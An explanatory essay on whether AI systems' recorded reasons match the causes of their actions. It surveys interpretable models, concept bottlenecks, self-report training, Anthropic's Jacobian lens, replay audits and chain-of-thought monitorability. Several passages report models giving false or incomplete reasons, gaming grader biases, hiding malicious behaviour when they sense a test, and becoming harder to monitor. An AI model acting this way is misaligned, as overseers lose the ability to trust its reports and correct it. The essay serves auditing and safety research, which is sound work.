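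Nguyen and colleagues point out that when driving depends more on the stated reason, mistakes in the reason reach the steering and brakes. Alpamayo 1.5 is the model most exposed to this risk. Its path responded to the meaning of its reasons more consistently than any other model's in these tests, and a third of its reasons in DriveAlignBench were unreliable. On one empty suburban road in CARLA, it got stuck in all four runs while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time, so the false reasons were probably part of why the car had stopped.

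## Ways to make recorded reasons match causes

If a system calculates its action only from its recorded reasons, those reasons are certain to be among the causes. Alpamayo 1.5 only partly meets this condition, because its path depends on camera images as well as its recorded reasons. A short rule that anyone can read meets it fully. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models of this kind instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

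Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that come from a second model built to imitate the first. The imitation can't match the original everywhere, because then it could replace the original. If it matches 90% of predictions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group their case belongs to. It may also reach the right prediction from the wrong inputs. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an imitation could use race instead and still predict fairly well. A defendant would then read that the model had counted their race against them, although the model never used it. This objection applies less to the Shapley calculation because it scores records with the lender's own model.

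Rudin argues that simple models can predict as well as opaque ones when data comes in tables with meaningful columns, although many people accept opaque models because they expect otherwise. She reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict rearrest and that needs more than 130 factors. Models with fewer inputs are also less exposed to data errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and the recorded reasons could then be faithful to the model but inaccurate about the person.

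Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box. But her examples come mostly from criminal justice, healthcare, finance and power grids, where data is often in tables, and she accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images than earlier methods. A model as simple as three rules about age and past crimes would also be inadequate for interpreting email or steering a car through a junction.

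### Named concepts before the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a compromise for inputs such as images. One network, $g$, reads a knee x-ray and gives a value to each of ten named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. A second, smaller network, $f$, sees only those values and grades the arthritis:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, such as a bone spur, from an X-ray and then uses a function $f$ to predict the outcome from those concepts alone. Software could log the concepts as reason codes. A radiologist who thinks the bone spur is a flaw in the image can change its value and rerun $f$, which tests whether the recorded reason affects the prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the models became substantially more accurate than a standard network.

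They trained the two networks in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns from concept labels supplied by people. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the concept values that $g$ predicts. In joint training, both networks are trained together, so $g$'s concept values can change to improve $f$'s predictions. The table compares the three methods on knee x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, for which the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour.

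| Training | Typical error in knee grade (four-level scale) | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the x-rays. On the birds, it cost between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points, and joint training cost least.

Despite these results, $g$ may not find each concept where a person would look for it. The researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow is labelled "black wings" even if the photograph hides its wings. A network could therefore do well by recognising the crow from its beak and then predicting the attributes assigned to crows. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input affected each concept and found that they did not correspond to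 anything meaningful. The code "black wings" could then be a real cause of the answer "crow" and still mislead anyone who took it to mean that the network had detected black wings.

### What a concept's value can hide

A concept's value is often a decimal such as 0.83, and the exact number can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose one hospital treats most of the severe cases and prints its initials on its x-rays. In joint training, $g$ could learn to give bone spurs 0.83 when the initials are present and 0.93 when they aren't, and $f$ could learn to raise the grade at 0.83. The log would record a bone spur in both cases, even though the initials had raised the grade in one. Researchers call this leakage. A similar problem arises in the text classifiers that Jacovi and Goldberg examined, where the positions of the selected words could reveal the class.

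One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If that limit is 80% and the model reaches 85%, 5 points must come from something other than those concepts.

Another approach measures information concept by concept. Let $H$ be the uncertainty about the correct answer, $T$ the part of it that the concept's true value removes, and $P$ the part that the predicted value removes. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines the concept-task leakage as

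$$\frac{P - T}{H}$$

or as zero if that figure is negative. If half the patients have severe arthritis, $H$ is 1 bit. If the true bone-spur label removes 0.30 bits and the predicted value removes 0.35, the leakage is 0.05. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much two concepts reveal about each other.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, from one training run of each.

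| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last design leaks almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept values would be useless as reason codes. A low leakage score is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether the concepts affect the answer. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests this by entering correct and then incorrect concept values. When all the values were wrong, its proposed model lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model, which suggests that the proposed model relied on them more. The paper also considers another explanation, that its model simply had a larger bottleneck.

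Leakage can also make human corrections harmful. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which software replaces a concept's internal score with a standard low or high value (the 5th or 95th percentile of its normal range). A radiologist who confirms a bone spur this way would also erase the signal about the hospital, which could make the grade less accurate.

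*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several designs deliberately let the final network use information from the image beyond the listed concepts, and that restricting them to those concepts can substantially reduce performance. This is a reasonable defence of the extra information if the aim is accuracy. For an audit log, however, such a drop in performance is a sign that the list lacks something the model needs, and adding a named concept would be better than letting the model use unlabelled information.

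Rounding every value to yes or no would prevent $g$ from passing information through the decimals. Ten yes-or-no concepts still allow 1,024 combinations, so $g$ could use an unusual one to indicate the hospital. But some of the logged concepts would then be false, and a radiologist could catch them by looking at the x-ray. Independent training also helps, because $f$ isn't trained on the predicted values and so can't learn a hidden meaning for them. With independent training, the bird model misidentified 24.0% of the photographs instead of 19.9%.

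A developer could try the same arrangement with a language model by letting it choose only a reason code, which a lookup table turns into an action. RENAL_DOSE would then certainly cause the hold. However, if 20 codes all lead to a hold, the model might decide to hold for some other reason and pick any of them. The action would then depend on the model's choice to hold, not on which code it picked. The arrangement works better when each code states a fact that other software can check, such as a kidney function value under 30.

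### Macbeth's condo

Another approach trains the model to describe its decision without changing the decision itself. The difficulty is knowing which description is correct. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that the researchers had chosen at random.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily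 it weighted each attribute, so it could not see its earlier choices and infer the weights from them.

Next, they trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been given, so the models chose by their own assumptions about what each character would like. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

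| Preferences tested | Report training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the researchers | Before | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Set by the researchers | After | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | Before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | After | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had not learned the random preferences, and their reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights, so common sense can't explain the result in the first row. The trained models came close to the highest correlation found in people, about 0.80.

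With a correlation of 0.74, the reports account for only about 55% of the variation in the weights (0.74 squared), so a reason code meant to identify the heaviest factor could easily be wrong. The reports also describe how a model makes a type of choice, averaged over ten answers, while a reason code has to explain a single decision.

The transfer to the models' own preferences is encouraging but weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result with random weights. If a model has a good idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would like, it could use that idea both to choose a cereal and to describe the choice. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, and they did not test whether the skill extends beyond weighing attributes.

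### Predicting the effect of a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of intervention tests. In one task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer of an open model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In a second task, they replaced part of the model's internal state. For example, while the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", they inserted values from "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy again had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

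| Model making the prediction | Whether the hint mattered (score out of 100) | Full prediction about the hint correct (%) | Full prediction about the internal change correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 44.4 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama, trained to explain Qwen | 70.5 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen, trained to explain Qwen | 87.0 | 83.4 | 64.0 |

Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered in roughly half. The training therefore corrected the same kind of omission that the planted-cue experiments had found.

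Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama to "privileged access" to its own workings. Results from their third task, describing what kind of text activates a given internal feature, suggest that what matters is how similar the explaining model is to the model it explains. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, but the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77 on the same ones. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64 to 74, depending on how the researchers translated the features into its internal format.

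The skill carried over to new questions and new internal features. But each of the three tasks had its own trained explainer, so the results don't show that learning one task helps with another. The hints also all had the same form, so a model trained on "Hint: A" might not report being swayed by a professor's opinion or an applicant's surname.

The model that explains a decision is also slightly different from the model that made it, because only the copy received the training. An organisation could find this convenient, since it could keep its tested model in service and use the trained copy to write the reason codes, but it would have to retrain the copy whenever it changed the original. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always check such explanations against more rigorous methods.

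### Soccer and rugby

One such method looks for the stated reason inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the "Jacobian lens", which lists the words that a model's internal state inclines it to say, now or later. Anthropic also published a plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models*.

The lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last. Let $h_\ell$ be the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ its state at the last layer. The researchers measured how small changes in the first affect the second, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts and the positions within them:

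$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ converts it to the format of the last layer, and the model's output step then turns it into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts shows what the state tends to make the model say in general, not just in one text.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model answered "Rugby", so the state that the lens had read was a cause of the report.

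They also split the internal representations of concepts into the part that the lens can read, about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the readable part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

An auditor could adapt this to a loan that a language model has refused with the code LATE_PAYMENTS. The auditor would first check whether "late" appears in the lens as the model decides, then remove that direction and see whether the refusal disappears. They would repeat the removal test with a concept linked to the applicant's surname. This intervention leaves the application unchanged, so the auditor doesn't have to give the model an altered or implausible file.

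The second step is essential. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens but the model copied the sentence as usual. When they told models to ignore a concept, it still appeared more often than if they had never mentioned it. A lender that instructs its model to ignore surnames might therefore find surnames in the lens whether or not they influenced the decision.

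The lens can also miss a property that the model uses. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked when the events took place. So the model may have used the surname even if the lens doesn't show it.

The lens has helped find hidden motives. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to biases in the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. The researchers knew what these models had learned, so the words were easier to recognise than they would be in an ordinary audit.

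The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. An organisation that rents a model over the internet can't see the model's internal state. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method does not depend on access to Claude. But Anthropic's swap tests measured what a model reports about itself, and none of these studies compared the lens with the reason codes in a decision log.

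### Three hundred replays

An organisation without access to an agent's internal state can still replay a sample of the agent's decisions with the stated cause changed, as in the test that raised the kidney figure to 90. If the action stays the same, the tester counts a mismatch. Comparing the agent's log with other records can show that it took the action it reported, but checking the reason requires a replay test like this one.

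If a share $p$ of decisions would fail the test, the chance that $n$ independent replays find no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%. With 300 replays,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If 300 replays produce no mismatches, the upper limit on the mismatch rate is about 1%. One mismatch would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 replays without a mismatch. The size of the log hardly matters, but the tester must pick the decisions at random, because 300 decisions about the same drug would test only one rule.

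This is a strong result for little work, and it needs no theory of how the model works. It is much weaker for AI models than for simple rules, partly because language models answer at random to some degree. Suppose a model refuses a certain payment half the time, whatever the stated cause. Changing the cause will then appear to lift the refusal in half the replays, and half the false codes will pass. If a replay catches a false code with probability $d$, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the true rate is below about

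$$\frac{0.01}{d}$$

With $d = 0.5$, the limit is 2%, and with $d = 0.1$ it is 10%.

A true reason code can also fail a replay test by chance. If the stated cause raises the probability of refusal from 70% to 90%, it matters, but a single replay without it will still end in refusal 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 60 runs with the cause and 60 without. Testing 300 decisions this way takes about 36,000 runs.

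The altered input may also be unrealistic. If the tester raises the kidney figure to 90 but the doctor's notes mention dialysis, a language model may hold the order because the file contradicts itself, so a true reason code could fail the test. Changing the notes too would make the file consistent, but the tester would then have changed more than the stated cause. A model may also detect that a file looks artificial. Anthropic's researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during safety tests, and removing those concepts sometimes brought out concealed malicious behaviour. A replay that looks like a test may therefore measure how the model behaves in tests rather than in real use.

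Rare actions are the hardest to cover. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, such as deleting a patient's records. A random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. All 100 could have false codes while the overall mismatch rate stayed far below 1%. Auditors can replay the dangerous actions separately in a simulation, where nothing real gets deleted. But even if all 100 pass, that only shows that the mismatch rate for future actions of that kind is below about 3%, assuming they are similar to the ones tested.

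### Rewarding a convincing reason

A tempting shortcut is to have another model grade each stated reason and to reward high grades in training. In reinforcement learning, the total reward might be

$$R = R_{\text{action}}(a) + w\,R_{\text{reason}}(r)$$

where $a$ is the action, $r$ is the text of the reason and $w$ sets how much the text counts. Nothing in this sum depends on whether $r$ caused $a$.

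Suppose a professor's opinion sways a model towards answer D on a chemistry question. In some attempts the model writes that it is deferring to the professor, and in others it gives a chemical argument. Both earn the same reward for the answer, but a grader who values sound chemistry will prefer the argument. Training then teaches the model to give the argument more often and mention the professor less, even though the professor's opinion influences the answer as much as before, so the recorded reasons become more plausible but less complete. Nvidia's driving model showed a similar pattern when a reward for its reasons raised their grades but lowered their agreement with its path.

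The effect of training on stated reasons depends on how they are graded. Li and colleagues also trained on stated reasons, but they took the correct answer from a rerun without the hint, so a convincing but false reason received no reward. Training on what a model says can even change what causes its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the related concepts from its internal state largely reversed the improvement. But grading only the text doesn't ensure that the stated reasons match the causes.

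In guidelines dated 29 September 2026, OpenAI advised developers not to show automated graders a model's chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, during reinforcement learning, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The graders can still score what the model does. The rationale, given in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that reasoning may reveal things that training teaches a model to keep out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

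The direct evidence so far shows no clear harm from breaking this rule. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had accidentally seen chains of thought. It disclosed this on 7 May 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was among the affected models, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. The company's announcement, which CommunityOne reposted as *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, describes the grading as limited and reports no clear evidence that the models became harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. However, because the grading was limited and accidental, this is weak evidence about the effects of deliberate, sustained grading.

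There is better evidence that hiding the reasoning from graders isn't enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. GPT-6 Astra later showed a substantial decrease in monitorability, although OpenAI already had a policy against grading chains of thought. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI had found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now measures monitorability during training and before deployment.

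The rule also leaves most reason codes unprotected. A code or rationale that an agent writes into a log field is part of its output, which graders normally see. If graders prefer tidy, respectable reasons, training will favour those reasons in the field that auditors read. To avoid this, a developer would have to hide that field from graders too, or grade it only against the result of a replay.
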